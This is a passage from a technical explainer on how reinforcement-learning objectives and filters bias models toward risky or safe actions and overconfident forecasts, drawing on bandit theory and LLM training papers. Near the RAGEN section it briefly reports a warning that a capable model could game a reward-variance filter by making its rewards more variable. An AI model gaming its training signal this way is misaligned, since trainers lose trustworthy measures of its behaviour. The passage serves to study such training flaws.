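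Removing the division makes the updates smaller. In the opening example, the advantages shrink from 1 to 0.04 after a "yes" and 0.21 after a "no". Other parts of the training objective, such as a penalty for moving away from the original model, keep their size, so they gain influence. A trainer can restore the size of the updates without using a different divisor for each outcome. One way is to multiply all advantages by a fixed number. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses a factor of 6, which led to faster improvement than GRPO's normalization in a diagnostic run. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) instead divides by a running estimate of the standard deviation over all questions. On one model, the results differed from those of GRPO's scaling by no more than the variation between runs.

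The format reward needs separate attention, given the 0% result in *GDPO*. A response's readability doesn't depend on how the event turns out, so normalizing the format reward alone would not change the balance between "yes" and "no". A trainer could normalize the format reward and leave the Brier reward undivided, though this combination still needs testing.

Accuracy is a poor warning sign during training. In experiments by Bereket and Leskovec and by Ye and colleagues, it barely changed while the probabilities got worse. A proper score on held-out events, calculated at every checkpoint, is much more sensitive. A growing share of forecasts near 0% and 100% is also a reason to investigate, particularly if the events given 99% don't happen about 99% of the time.

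A more direct check is to take questions with similar forecasts and compare the average standard deviation of rewards within each group for events that happened and events that didn't. If it is twice as large for events that didn't happen, dividing rewards by the standard deviation would push the forecast for a 70% event toward 82%. This difference is normal under a proper score and is harmless unless the program divides by the standard deviation. The trainer should also read some of the responses, because Turtel and colleagues' model could produce gibberish and still end with a reasonable probability.

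## Whether the learning rule comes to prefer safe or risky actions

A well-calibrated model can still favor or avoid gambles. Researchers often study such choices in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only the payoff of the one it picked. On average, an unbiased policy gradient does not favor arms with more or less variable payoffs, but several other learning rules do. Even with a neutral rule, a learner can settle on one arm by chance.

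### Bad luck that goes uncorrected

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between an option that always pays 0 and a gamble that pays 1 or −1 with equal chance. A learner that loses its first gamble may stop gambling and never find out that the loss was bad luck. A learner that wins keeps gambling, and later results bring its estimate back toward the true average of zero. New data therefore correct overestimates but not underestimates. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and would never again sit on a cold one. They show that it biases learning against risky and unfamiliar options, so a learner can look risk-averse even if it doesn't dislike risk.

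A learner can underestimate an option even if it keeps trying it after bad early results. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) describes a learner that tries an option twice, then tries it ten more times if the average so far is positive and only once more if it is not. The payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the first two payoffs average 1, the expected final average is 2/12, or 0.17. If they average −1, it is −2/3, or −0.67. The bad start has more effect because only one new payoff is averaged with it, rather than ten. Across all starts, the final average has a mean of −0.14, and 58.7% of learners end up with an average below zero.

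For k early tries, followed by h more after a good start or l more after a bad one, the expected final average is

$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}$$

The bias is proportional to the standard deviation, so of two options with the same true mean, the more variable one looks worse. With a standard deviation of 5, the mean final average is −0.71. The bias fades as samples accumulate. Learners that use Bayes' rule, which gives small samples less weight, have no bias on average. But Denrell proves that if payoffs and prior beliefs follow normal distributions, and good early results lead to more sampling, most of these learners still end up with an estimate that is too low.

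Whether a learner comes to prefer a gamble depends on the gamble's skew as well as its variance. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (Denrell, 2007) shows that a risk-neutral learner can come to prefer a sure payment to a symmetric gamble with the same mean, even if it follows the best possible learning policy. If the gamble is negatively skewed, with frequent small gains and rare large losses, learning can produce risk seeking instead.

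For example, suppose a learner keeps gambling as long as its average payoff is above zero. If the gamble pays 1 nine times in ten and loses 9 otherwise, 53% of such learners are still gambling after six tries, because they have not yet seen a loss. If the gamble instead loses 1 nine times in ten and pays 9 otherwise, only 10% are still gambling by then. Both gambles have a mean of zero and the same variance.

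In seven studies of choice, Olschewski, Spektor and Le Mens found that people seemed to prefer negatively skewed options because those options had the higher payoff in most direct comparisons. The researchers could shift choices even between options with identical payoff distributions by changing which option had the higher payoff most often.

Denrell's 2007 model also implies that learners take more risks when they can see the outcomes of options they passed up, because they keep getting data on an option after it has turned out badly. Models trained to forecast have this advantage, since one recorded outcome can be used to score any forecast they might have made. The hot stove effect is more of a concern for agents that choose experiments or trades, though a trainer can sometimes score the action an agent rejected, for instance by looking up the later price of an asset it decided not to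 buy.

### A rule that learns to play safe

Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, prove that a common algorithm called epsilon-greedy can come to avoid a risky action almost entirely. The algorithm usually picks the action with the highest average payoff so far, but in a small share of rounds, ε, it explores by picking an action at random. When one action always pays 0 and the other pays 1 or −1 with equal chance, the probability that it picks the safe action approaches one.

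The theorem requires the exploration rate to fall to zero, but slowly enough that the expected number of random picks grows without limit. A rate of 1/t in round t meets this condition, although it gives only about 14 random picks on average in the first million rounds. The safe arm must have a fixed payoff, and no other arm can have a higher mean. The other arms must have either continuous payoff distributions that are symmetric around their means or two equally likely payoffs, as in the example.

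The proof follows the running total of the gamble's payoffs. When the total is above zero, the algorithm gambles almost every round, so the total changes quickly and soon falls below zero. If the gamble is fair, the total has less than a 2% chance of staying above zero through the first 1,000 gambles. When the total is below zero, the algorithm gambles only while exploring, so the total can stay there for a very long time. As the algorithm explores less, the share of rounds with the total below zero grows to nearly all of them.

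With exploration fixed at 10%, the algorithm has a 95% chance of picking the gamble next when the total is above zero and a 5% chance when it is below, so the total changes 19 times as often above zero. In the long run, the probability that the total is on a given side of zero is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its movement there. The odds of it being below zero rather than above are therefore √19 to 1, or about 81% to 19%. The algorithm ends up gambling in about 22% of rounds, while a risk-neutral one would gamble in 50%.

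Haupt and Narayanan correct the bias by giving more weight to payoffs from arms the algorithm was unlikely to pick. They divide each payoff by the square root of the probability of picking that arm. The table shows the long-run effects of this correction and a stronger one, again with 10% exploration.

| How each payoff counts | Chance that the total is below zero | Rounds spent gambling |
|---|---|---|
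| Unchanged | 81% | 22% |
| Divided by the square root of the pick probability | 50% | 50% |
| Divided by the pick probability | 19% | 78% |

Dividing by the square root of the probability makes the total equally variable on both sides of zero. Dividing by the full probability is the standard way to remove sampling bias from an estimate, but it makes the total move faster below zero than above, and the algorithm becomes risk-seeking. Simulations by Haupt and Narayanan show the same reversal. Unbiased estimates of each arm's value therefore don't guarantee risk-neutral choices when the algorithm picks the arm with the highest estimate.

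The square-root correction is proven to make the algorithm risk-neutral only when there are two arms with a mean of zero, one of them with a fixed payoff, and exploration fades more slowly than 1/√t. In a simulation with a third, worse arm, the algorithm was no longer risk-neutral.

Their other correction works for any number of arms. It adds a bonus to each arm's average:

$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N}}$$

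Here t is the number of rounds so far, N is how often the algorithm has picked the arm, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. After 1,000 rounds with ρ = 2, an arm with 10 tries gets a bonus of 1.66 and an arm with 990 tries gets 0.17. If the first arm is a gamble that has averaged −1 and the second always gives 0, the gamble scores 0.66 and the safe arm scores 0.17, so the algorithm tries the gamble again. The bonus has to be large enough, since in the simulations ρ = 2 gave nearly neutral behavior and ρ = 0.02 did not.

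The bias can also delay learning when the risky action is better. In one simulation, the safe arm gave a reward of 0 and the risky arm gave a random reward between −1 and 1.2, averaging 0.1. Epsilon-greedy eventually finds the better arm, but it favored the safe one for a long time first. When both arms' rewards varied, the algorithm still preferred the less variable one, though not with a probability approaching one. Haupt and Narayanan worry about lending in particular, because a lender that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan.

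### Overrating the best-looking option

Noisy estimates can also make risky actions look too good. Q-learning, an older reinforcement learning method, estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. To update an estimate, it adds the reward just received to the highest estimated value among the actions available next. The highest estimate tends to be one that is too high by chance, so this maximum is too high on average, an error called maximization bias.

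Suppose an agent can stop and receive 0.2, or continue and choose among four gambles that each pay 1 or −1 with equal chance. Continuing is worth 0 on average, so the agent should stop. But suppose it tries each gamble once and values continuing at the highest of the four results. That result is 1 unless all four gambles lose, which happens one time in 16. Its average is therefore 15/16 − 1/16 = 0.875, which makes continuing look much better than stopping. If the gambles paid 0.1 or −0.1, the average would be 0.0875 and the agent would stop.

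More data reduces the problem. After 100 tries of each gamble, the highest average exceeds the true value by only about 0.1. An agent that keeps acting on an overestimate collects results that correct it, but the bias is more dangerous when an agent learns from a fixed record of past behavior, because it can't collect those results. Double Q-learning, a common remedy, uses one set of results to pick the best-looking action and another to estimate its value. In the example, the estimate for the chosen gamble then averages 0, the true value.

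Maximization bias comes from taking a maximum over estimated values. PPO, RLOO and GRPO compare rollouts with an average instead, so the bias doesn't arise in their basic updates. A trainer can reintroduce something similar by keeping only the best-scoring attempts.

### How a policy commits too early

Policy gradients have a different weakness. Each update changes which actions the policy samples next, so an early preference that arose by chance can reinforce itself. Chung and colleagues showed this with two arms that always gave rewards of 1 and 0. They used the natural policy gradient, a variant that, in this setting, divides each update by the probability of the sampled arm, so rare choices move the policy further. With a baseline of −1 and 100 trials at each of three step sizes, the policy settled on the worse arm in 5%, 14% and 22% of trials, from the smallest step size to the largest.

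The cause is the low baseline. The worse arm's reward of 0 is one point above the baseline of −1, so picking that arm makes it more likely to be picked again. If the policy starts at even odds with a step size of 0.5 and picks the worse arm three times in a row, the probability of the better arm falls from 50% to 27%, then 16%, then 9%. On average, each update still moves the log-odds toward the better arm by 0.5, because a single pick of the better arm would move them a long way (almost 11 when its probability is 9%). But each pick of the worse arm makes a pick of the better arm less likely, and about 24% of runs that start at even odds never pick the better arm.

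Chung and colleagues call this committal behavior. It can't happen in this example with a baseline between 0 and 1, because picking the better arm makes that arm more likely and picking the worse arm makes it less likely.

One experiment separated this effect from variance using a problem with three arms paying 1, 0.7 and 0. It raised or lowered the minimum-variance baseline by 0.5, either of which increases the variance by the same amount. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the arm paying 0.7, while every run with the higher baseline reached the best arm. Even with the minimum-variance baseline, some runs failed to reach the best arm. The policy's expected reward worked well as a baseline, which is encouraging because PPO, RLOO and GRPO all use estimates of it.

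Whether an algorithm settles on the best arm also depends on its update rule. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proves that the plain policy gradient finds the best arm with probability approaching one. The natural policy gradient, and a version that divides each update by the length of the gradient, both have some chance of settling permanently on a worse arm. When they use the exact gradient instead of samples, both reliably find the best arm, and much faster than the plain policy gradient. Mei and colleagues also prove a general trade-off between speed and certainty. An algorithm with no outside information about which arm is best can be certain to find it only if its error shrinks no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

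All these results assume that each arm always gives the same reward, so chance only affects which arm the policy samples. When rewards vary, an inferior arm that does well on its first few tries can start the same spiral. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural policy gradient still finds the best arm in this case if the baseline is the policy's expected reward and the algorithm takes smaller steps after picking a rare arm. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so the paper attributes the baseline's benefit to less aggressive updates. But the proof sets the baseline and the step size using the true mean rewards, which a trainer can only estimate.

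Commitment means becoming certain about an action too early. It can happen without a preference for risk, as in the examples with fixed payoffs, where no action was risky. When the choice is between a safe action and a gamble, the policy can commit to either one.

Unlike epsilon-greedy, the plain policy gradient doesn't tend to get stuck on the safe action. Take the earlier choice between a sure 0.5 and a fair gamble on 1 or 0, with the ideal baseline of 0.5. If the policy gambles 5% of the time, each gamble moves the log-odds of gambling by 0.475 times the learning rate. If it gambles 95% of the time, each gamble moves them by only 0.025 times the learning rate. Although the policy gambles more often at 95%, the variance of the movement per round is still 19 times smaller than at 5%.

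A policy that has drifted toward gambling therefore drifts back more slowly than one that has drifted toward the safe action. If many runs start from even odds, the average share of gambling rises slightly above 50%, even though the average update to the log-odds is always zero. Smaller steps and more independent rollouts per update reduce this effect because they reduce the drift that causes it.

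### A language model chooses between two arms

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on a bandit problem with a safe arm and a risky one. The prompt gave only the arms' names, such as Phoenix and Dragon, and the model had to guess from them which arm had the higher average reward. Phoenix always gave a reward of 0.15. Dragon gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 25% and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.25. The main experiments used a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 16 rollouts per prompt.

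Training favored Dragon. In a related test, the researchers trained the model to choose between Teacher and Engineer, where Engineer was the risky arm and had the higher average payoff. When the model then chose between Librarian and Trader, it picked the better arm 100% of the time. When the payoffs went against what the professions suggest, it picked the better arm only 67.6% of the time. Without written reasoning, the two figures were 81.3% and 56.3%. The model's choices therefore depended on both learned payoffs and associations with the names.

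A risk-neutral agent would also choose the risky arm, because its average reward is higher, so this result isn't evidence of risk seeking. It does show that training can favor the arm with the higher average even when the safe arm gives the larger reward in three out of four comparisons. A test of risk preference would need equal averages, for example by setting the safe arm's reward to 0.25.

GRPO's standard-deviation normalization could make the better arm hard to learn here. The table shows the average advantage of the risky rollouts minus that of the safe ones, assuming each risky rollout's outcome is drawn independently. A positive number means training favors the risky arm.

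| Risky rollouts out of 16 | Mean subtracted | Also divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| 4 | +0.10 | −0.19 |
| 2 | +0.10 | −0.89 |

When all the risky rollouts lose, the rewards in the group are close together, so dividing by their standard deviation greatly magnifies the loss. When one of them wins, the rewards are far apart, so the division shrinks the gain. If the policy rarely picks the risky arm, GRPO therefore pushes it further toward the safe arm, even though the risky one is better. The direction of this push depends on the skew of the gamble's payoffs. The division would favor a gamble with frequent small gains and rare large losses, and it would be neutral for one that is equally likely to pay a fixed amount more or less than the safe arm.

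In the RAGEN experiments, GRPO did worse than PPO on the bandit task and became unstable sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that PPO's second network gives smoother estimates of the reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards may also have contributed, but the experiments don't test the two explanations separately.

The model's reasoning also became repetitive. Before training, it gave varied guesses about what dragons and phoenixes symbolize. By step 150, its responses were nearly identical statements that it would pick Dragon. In a similar run, average reasoning length fell from 66 tokens to 18. Short reasoning makes sense when one arm is always better, but the runs also became unstable. In the PPO run, the spread of rewards bottomed out around step 70, average reward peaked around step 120, and update size spiked around step 170. Wang and colleagues call this pattern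 the Echo Trap and recommend watching the spread of rewards as an early warning.

Their remedy includes an early version of the reward-variance filter discussed above, which by default keeps the 25% of prompts whose rewards vary most. On the game FrozenLake, keeping the top 75% of prompts extended stable PPO training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping the top half prevented the collapse. In the follow-up, *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues tested the idea on Sokoban, a puzzle with no randomness. Training only on the quarter of prompts with the most varied rewards gave a 21.1% success rate, compared with 11.0% for the quarter with the least varied rewards.

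They explain that when rewards vary little, other terms in the training objective, such as the penalty for moving away from the original model, dominate the update. These terms don't depend on the prompt, so they push the model toward reasoning that looks the same for every prompt.

A filter that keeps the groups with the most reward variance would exaggerate the value of RAGEN's risky arm. Suppose each group has eight safe and eight risky rollouts with RAGEN's payoffs and independent outcomes. Rewards vary most in groups where the risky arm won unusually often, so in the quarter of groups with the most variance, it wins about 45% of the time, although its true rate is 25%. The filter would exaggerate the arm's value even if both arms had the same average reward. The RAGEN model that chose the better arm every time was trained with such a filter, so we can't tell from its success what an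 unbiased policy gradient would have learned.

Wang and colleagues warn that a capable model could exploit the filter by making its rewards more variable. If a risky arm is available, the model could do this without intending to, because gambling raises the variance.

### From bandits to large models

*Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) compares bandit problems with training a language model on one question with a checkable answer. Training is easier in that the reward is fixed and a single success shows that the answer is right. It is harder in that the model could produce a huge number of related responses and nobody knows in advance how the starting model will behave. Noisy outcomes remove the advantage, because one profitable trade, for example, doesn't show that the trade was a good idea.

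Because the same parameters control the model's responses to similar trades, an unlucky result on one trade can make it less likely to take thousands of others. But the results of those other trades can also correct the mistake. The hot stove effect from the bandit results should therefore be weaker for a broad habit that many prompts test, such as placing large bets, than for an unusual action that the model rarely tries.

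Large models start training with strong habits, so they may rarely try some useful actions. If the starting model picks an action 1% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts includes it only about 15% of the time. When the action does appear, its first few results can determine whether the model tries it more often or stops trying it. A trainer can check for this by recording how often the model samples each important type of action, and can add exploration when one starts to disappear.

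Haupt and Narayanan's theorem doesn't apply directly to PPO, RLOO or GRPO, because these algorithms don't choose actions by tracking each one's average reward and picking the highest. It is more relevant to an agent that keeps notes on how well different tools or strategies have worked and then uses the one with the best record. Such an agent could learn to avoid strategies whose results vary, even if its parameters never change.

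The results on commitment are closer to how developers train language models, because researchers often interpret PPO as a form of natural policy gradient, as Mei and colleagues note. But the proofs cover simple policies with a separate parameter for each action, and they don't show how often a large model would get stuck on a worse action. Repeating the training with different random seeds gives some evidence of whether early commitment is happening. If every run avoids a gamble with the same average reward as the safe action, the learning rule or the starting model probably favors safety. If some runs end up gambling and others playing safe, early commitment is more likely, and smaller updates or a better baseline should help more than changing the reward.

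## Objectives and data filters that favour lucky gambles

An unbiased policy gradient favours neither high nor low variance, and some learning rules lead to risk aversion because the learner stops trying an option after a bad outcome. Other common training choices directly favour high variance. Examples include fine-tuning a model only on its successful attempts, scoring it by the best of several attempts, and replacing expected reward with an objective that gives extra weight to high rewards.

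One example shows how each of these works. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.6. A gamble gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 40% and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.4, which is 0.2 less than the safe action's. Maximizing expected reward therefore means choosing the safe action.

### Training only on successes

In rejection fine-tuning, a trainer samples many attempts, discards the failures so that the model doesn't learn to imitate their mistakes, and trains it to reproduce the rest. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as a standard way to train language-model agents.

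Suppose a policy gambles 10% of the time and the trainer keeps only attempts that scored at least 0.9. Out of 1,000 attempts, 900 are safe and score 0.6. About 40 of the 100 gambles win and score 1, and the rest score 0, so the filter keeps only the 40 wins. A model that reproduces this data gambles every time, and its average reward falls from 0.58 to 0.40. Collecting more data doesn't help, because a million attempts would yield about 40,000 wins and the filter would still remove every safe choice.

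The filter favors gambles only when its reward threshold is higher than the safe action's reward. Fitting the model to the kept attempts multiplies its odds of gambling by the gamble's chance of passing divided by the safe action's. With a threshold of 0.5, every safe attempt passes and 40% of gambles do, so the share of gambles falls from 10% to about 4%.

If the score needed to keep a sample rises with the model's own results, it can eventually exclude everything except winning gambles, without the trainer raising it. *Follow the Winners* (2026) adapts the cross-entropy method to reinforcement learning. This method keeps the best-scoring fraction of samples, refits the model to them and repeats. If gambles win 40% of the time and a trainer keeps exactly the best quarter of a large batch, breaking ties at random, gambling becomes 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 times as common each round until it reaches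 100%. Starting from 10%, the share rises to 16%, 26%, 41%, 66% and then 100%.

The result depends on how the filter treats ties. The basic version in *Follow the Winners* keeps every sample that equals the threshold. If the policy starts out gambling 10% of the time, the threshold is 0.6, so the filter keeps all the safe attempts and gambling becomes rarer. But if the policy already gambles more than 62.5% of the time, winning gambles alone fill the top quarter, and one round removes the safe action.

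Filtering is less dangerous when every reward is 0 or 1. If the safe action succeeded 60% of the time and the gamble 40%, the kept attempts would favor the safe action by three to two. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this. For a prompt with success probability s, the average gradient over successful attempts is

$$\mathbb E[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\mid \text{success}]=\nabla\log s=\frac{\nabla s}{s}$$

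The ordinary policy gradient is ∇s, so filtering keeps the direction of each prompt's gradient and changes only its length. This gives a prompt with a 5% success rate ten times as much weight as one with a 50% success rate. Tajwar and colleagues want this weighting because it directs training toward hard problems. The proof assumes that each output is either right or wrong, but the same algebra works if each output succeeds with some fixed probability. With noisy outcomes like these, the weighting also directs training toward long shots whose rare successes are mostly luck.

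The danger of rewarding lucky gambles is clearest in tasks with graded rewards, such as trading profits or laboratory yields, where a reliable choice earns a middling score. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* addresses part of this problem by using a second model to mark which steps are worth learning, so that sound steps from failed attempts can stay in the training data. But lucky wins would also stay in the training data unless the second model rejected poor decisions that happened to turn out well.

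### Asking a model for a high return

A related method, best known from Decision Transformer, keeps all the data and labels each attempt with its total reward, or return. The model learns to predict the next action from the situation and the return that followed. An operator then specifies a high return and takes the action the model predicts.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that this method imitates luck. They collected 100,000 steps from a policy that chose at random among three actions. One always paid 1. Another also paid 1 half the time, but its losses were so large that it averaged −2.5. Among attempts that earned exactly 1, two-thirds had therefore used the safe action and one-third the gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 copies those proportions and earns

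$$\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times(-2.5)=-0.17$$

A perfect model with unlimited data would do the same, because the mistake is in using correct predictions about the data to choose actions. In the data, every gamble that earned 1 was a win, but asking the model for a return of 1 cannot make the next gamble win.

Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained this way reliably achieves a requested result if and only if knowing the result would not change the probabilities of the environment's responses to each action. A return usually fails this condition in a random environment. In the running example, a return of 1 reveals that the gamble won.

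Their fix, ESPER, replaces each attempt's return with the average return of similar attempts. One network sorts the attempts into clusters, and another predicts the world's next state from the cluster. Training penalizes the first network when its clusters improve the second's predictions, so the clusters come to reflect what the agent did and not its luck. ESPER then trains the policy on each cluster's average return. In the running example, every gamble would be assigned a return of 0.4, whether it won or lost, and every safe attempt 0.6. Asking the policy for the highest return then produces the safe action.

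In the gambling test, ESPER earned 1.0, while the ordinary method earned −0.02 even with the best choice of requested return. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, ESPER won 81% of games and the ordinary method won 57%. Using all 5 million recorded frames instead of 5% of them did not improve the ordinary method. But ESPER needs a good model of how the environment behaves, and its results can vary with the clusters it finds.

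### Scoring the best of several attempts

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines best-of-k as the expected reward of the highest-scoring of k rollouts. When every reward is 0 or 1, best-of-k equals pass@k, the probability that at least one rollout succeeds. Trainers first optimized pass@k to keep a model's answers diverse, and *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes how later work extended it to continuous rewards.

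Four safe attempts have a best score of 0.6. Four independent gambles have a best score of 1 unless they all lose, so their expected best score is 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87. Gambling is better even with two attempts, where the expected best score is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The best policy for four attempts gambles 84% of the time, because an occasional safe attempt still scores 0.6 when every gamble loses. Its expected best score over four attempts is 0.88, but it averages only 0.43 on a single attempt.

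Whether favouring gambles is a mistake depends on how people will use the model. A chemist who can run four syntheses and keep the best product should take the gamble. A fund that makes four trades has to keep all four results, so its average result matters. Problems arise when developers train a model for the best of four attempts and then deploy it for one.

Shared luck weakens the incentive to gamble but doesn't remove it. If all four gambles win or lose together, gambling every time scores only 0.4. But one gamble and one safe attempt together score 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76 on average, because training counts only the better result. The best policy therefore gambles 43% of the time. A single attempt by that policy scores 0.51 on average, compared with 0.6 for playing safe.

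Choosing among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, also means selecting among noisy results. Suppose a trainer has one checkpoint that always plays safe and ten that always gamble, and scores each on five decisions. A gambling checkpoint beats the safe one's average of 0.6 if it wins at least four times, which has a probability of 8.7%. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 60%. With 50 decisions per checkpoint, the chance that at least one beats the safe average drops to around 1%. *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of a physical cart that learns to swing up and balance a pole, found that the policy with the best single evaluation wasn't necessarily the best policy. The paper recommends a short evaluation to find promising candidates, then a longer one to choose among them.

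### Exponential utility and its cautious counterparts

A standard way to write an attitude to risk into the objective is exponential utility:

$$U_\beta=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

A positive β gives extra weight to high rewards, and a negative β to low ones. The formula approaches the ordinary expected reward as β approaches 0, and the highest possible reward as β becomes very large.

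To see how variance enters, expand e^{βR} as 1 + βR + β²R²/2, take the average and then the logarithm, and drop terms with higher powers of β. The result is

$$U_\beta\approx\text{mean}+\frac\beta2\times\text{variance}$$

The safe action has no variance, so its value is 0.6 at every β. The gamble has a variance of 0.24. The table compares its exact value with the approximation.

| β | Value of the gamble | Mean plus β/2 times variance | Preferred action |
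|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.21 | 0.16 | Safe |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Safe |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | Safe |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.64 | Gamble |
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.00 | Gamble |

The preference switches at a β of about 1.67. A mildly risk-seeking objective still favours the correct option here, because the gamble's lower mean outweighs the bonus for variance. The effect of β also depends on the units of the reward. If a trainer multiplies every reward by 10, a β of 0.2 has the same effect that a β of 2 had before. A β that is harmless for rewards between 0 and 1 can therefore be extreme for profits in dollars.

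Cautious objectives include exponential utility with a negative β and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The second can make a model reject a gamble that could win and can't lose. If the multiple is 2, the gamble's value is 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08, so the model would choose a sure 0 instead. Exponential utility never does this, because raising any possible reward always raises the gamble's value.

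Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 25%. It is 0.6 for the safe action and 0 for the gamble. CVaR can be hard to optimize because it depends only on those worst outcomes. A policy that gambles more than 42% of the time gets zero reward in at least 25% of its attempts, so its CVaR is 0. Gambling slightly less would not change that, so the objective provides no signal to gamble less.

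Risk aversion can also lower average reward. If the gamble won 70% of the time, its mean of 0.7 would make it the better action. Exponential utility with β = −1 would value it at 0.58, and CVaR over the worst half of outcomes would value it at 0.4, so both would still favour the safe action.

### Optimism from treating control as inference

Exponential utility can enter an algorithm without anyone choosing it. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews methods that turn the choice of an action into a question about probability. They suppose that an attempt went well, with higher rewards making this more likely, and calculate which actions the agent probably took. If the world is random, the value of an action a in situation s is then

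$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\mathbb E\left[e^{V(s')}\right]$$

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and V is its value. This calculation adds an exponential utility instead of the average of V, so a single excellent outcome can dominate the result even if disaster is more likely. Levine points out that this makes the agent risk-seeking.

The error arises because the calculation assumes that the attempt went well, which changes one's beliefs about the agent's luck as well as its action. In the running example with β = 2, the probability that a gamble won, given that the attempt went well, is 0.4e² / (0.6 + 0.4e²) = 83%. The algorithm plans as if its gambles will win that often, but they win only 40% of the time. Paster and colleagues found the same error in models that condition on return.

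Levine fixes this by allowing only the probabilities of the actions to change, while holding the probabilities of the world's responses at their true values. This is a form of variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution with a simpler one. The new objective is expected reward plus a bonus for entropy, the randomness in the choice of action. The logarithmic term in the equation above becomes a plain average of V.

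| β | Share of gambles, original inference | Share of gambles, repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 45% |
| 2 | 52% | 40% |
| 10 | 96% | 12% |

As β grows, reward matters more relative to randomness, and the original method moves almost entirely to the gamble while the repaired one moves toward the safe action. The two methods agree in a world without randomness.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) describes a small test designed to expose this flaw in algorithms that infer a reward from demonstrations. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe path, or try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state worth −100. An algorithm that assumes the demonstrator can control the world's randomness did poorly, while its causal version, which does not make this assumption, did well with the same kind of demonstrations.

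### The same choices applied to forecasts

Filters and best-of-k scores can also make forecasts overconfident, even with a proper scoring rule. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half of a model's forecasts are 70% and half are 90%. The trainer keeps only forecasts with a Brier penalty below 0.05. If the event happens, the 90% forecasts pass with a penalty of 0.01 and the 70% forecasts fail with 0.09. If it doesn't happen, every forecast fails. The model is therefore trained only on the 90% forecasts, although 70% has the better expected score.

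Best-of-k can favour random, extreme forecasts because all the attempts are scored against the same outcome. If an event has a 70% chance and all four attempts state 70%, the best one has an average penalty of 0.21, the same as a single attempt. If each attempt instead picks 0% or 100% independently with equal chance, at least one of the four is exactly right in 15 cases out of 16. The best one then has an average penalty of only 0.06, even though a single forecast from this model would be worthless.

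Exponential utility can have a similar effect. Suppose a trainer uses the log score with β = 2 and applies the formula separately to each question's rollouts. A model that states 70% every time gets an objective of −0.61. A model that states 100% in 70% of its attempts and 0% in the rest gets a better objective, −0.31. Its forecasts average to the correct 70%, but each one is as overconfident as possible. A trainer who uses a proper score to get honest probabilities should therefore take the ordinary average of that score, and shouldn't filter the forecasts by how well they scored.

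### Risk-seeking to find solutions

Some trainers choose a risk-seeking objective on purpose, because ordinary training can make a model repeat the few solutions it already finds. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, put exponential utility into GRPO and call the result RS-GRPO. It gives a rollout with reward r the advantage

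$$A=\frac1\beta\left(\frac{e^{\beta r}}{\text{group average of }e^{\beta r}}-1\right)$$

The first test of the objective used a bandit with 100 arms, each giving a fixed reward. The policy started near an arm with a reward of 0.6, while the best arm gave 1. Ordinary training settled at 0.6, and so did risk-seeking training with a β below 4. With a β of 4 or more, the policy found the best arm.

Jiang and colleagues then trained five language models on mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the DeepMath problems, using RS-GRPO instead of GRPO raised average pass@32 over six tests from 45.3% to 48.3% and single-attempt accuracy from 26.6% to 28.6%. For Qwen3-4B, pass@32 rose from 48.1% to 53.1% and single-attempt accuracy from 27.7% to 30.3%. They recommend β = 2 as the best compromise between the two measures.

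RS-GRPO was slightly less reliable than GRPO on easy problems. About 3% of the problems that GRPO had solved every time became slightly unreliable, while 1% moved the other way. On two of the five models, RS-GRPO still did worse than the untrained model when both had hundreds of attempts per problem.

These gains aren't evidence that taking gambles is useful. The reward in these experiments was 0 or 1, so the objective for a problem with success rate s is

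$$\frac1\beta\log\left(1+s(e^\beta-1)\right)$$

This always rises with s, so RS-GRPO and ordinary training rank solutions to any one problem the same way but weight the problems differently. With β = 2, a small improvement at a success rate of 5% counts 3.2 times as much as the same improvement at 50%. Pass@k also rises with s and gives hard problems more weight. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training on pass@k kept the policy's entropy high and the model gave more varied answers when it was uncertain.

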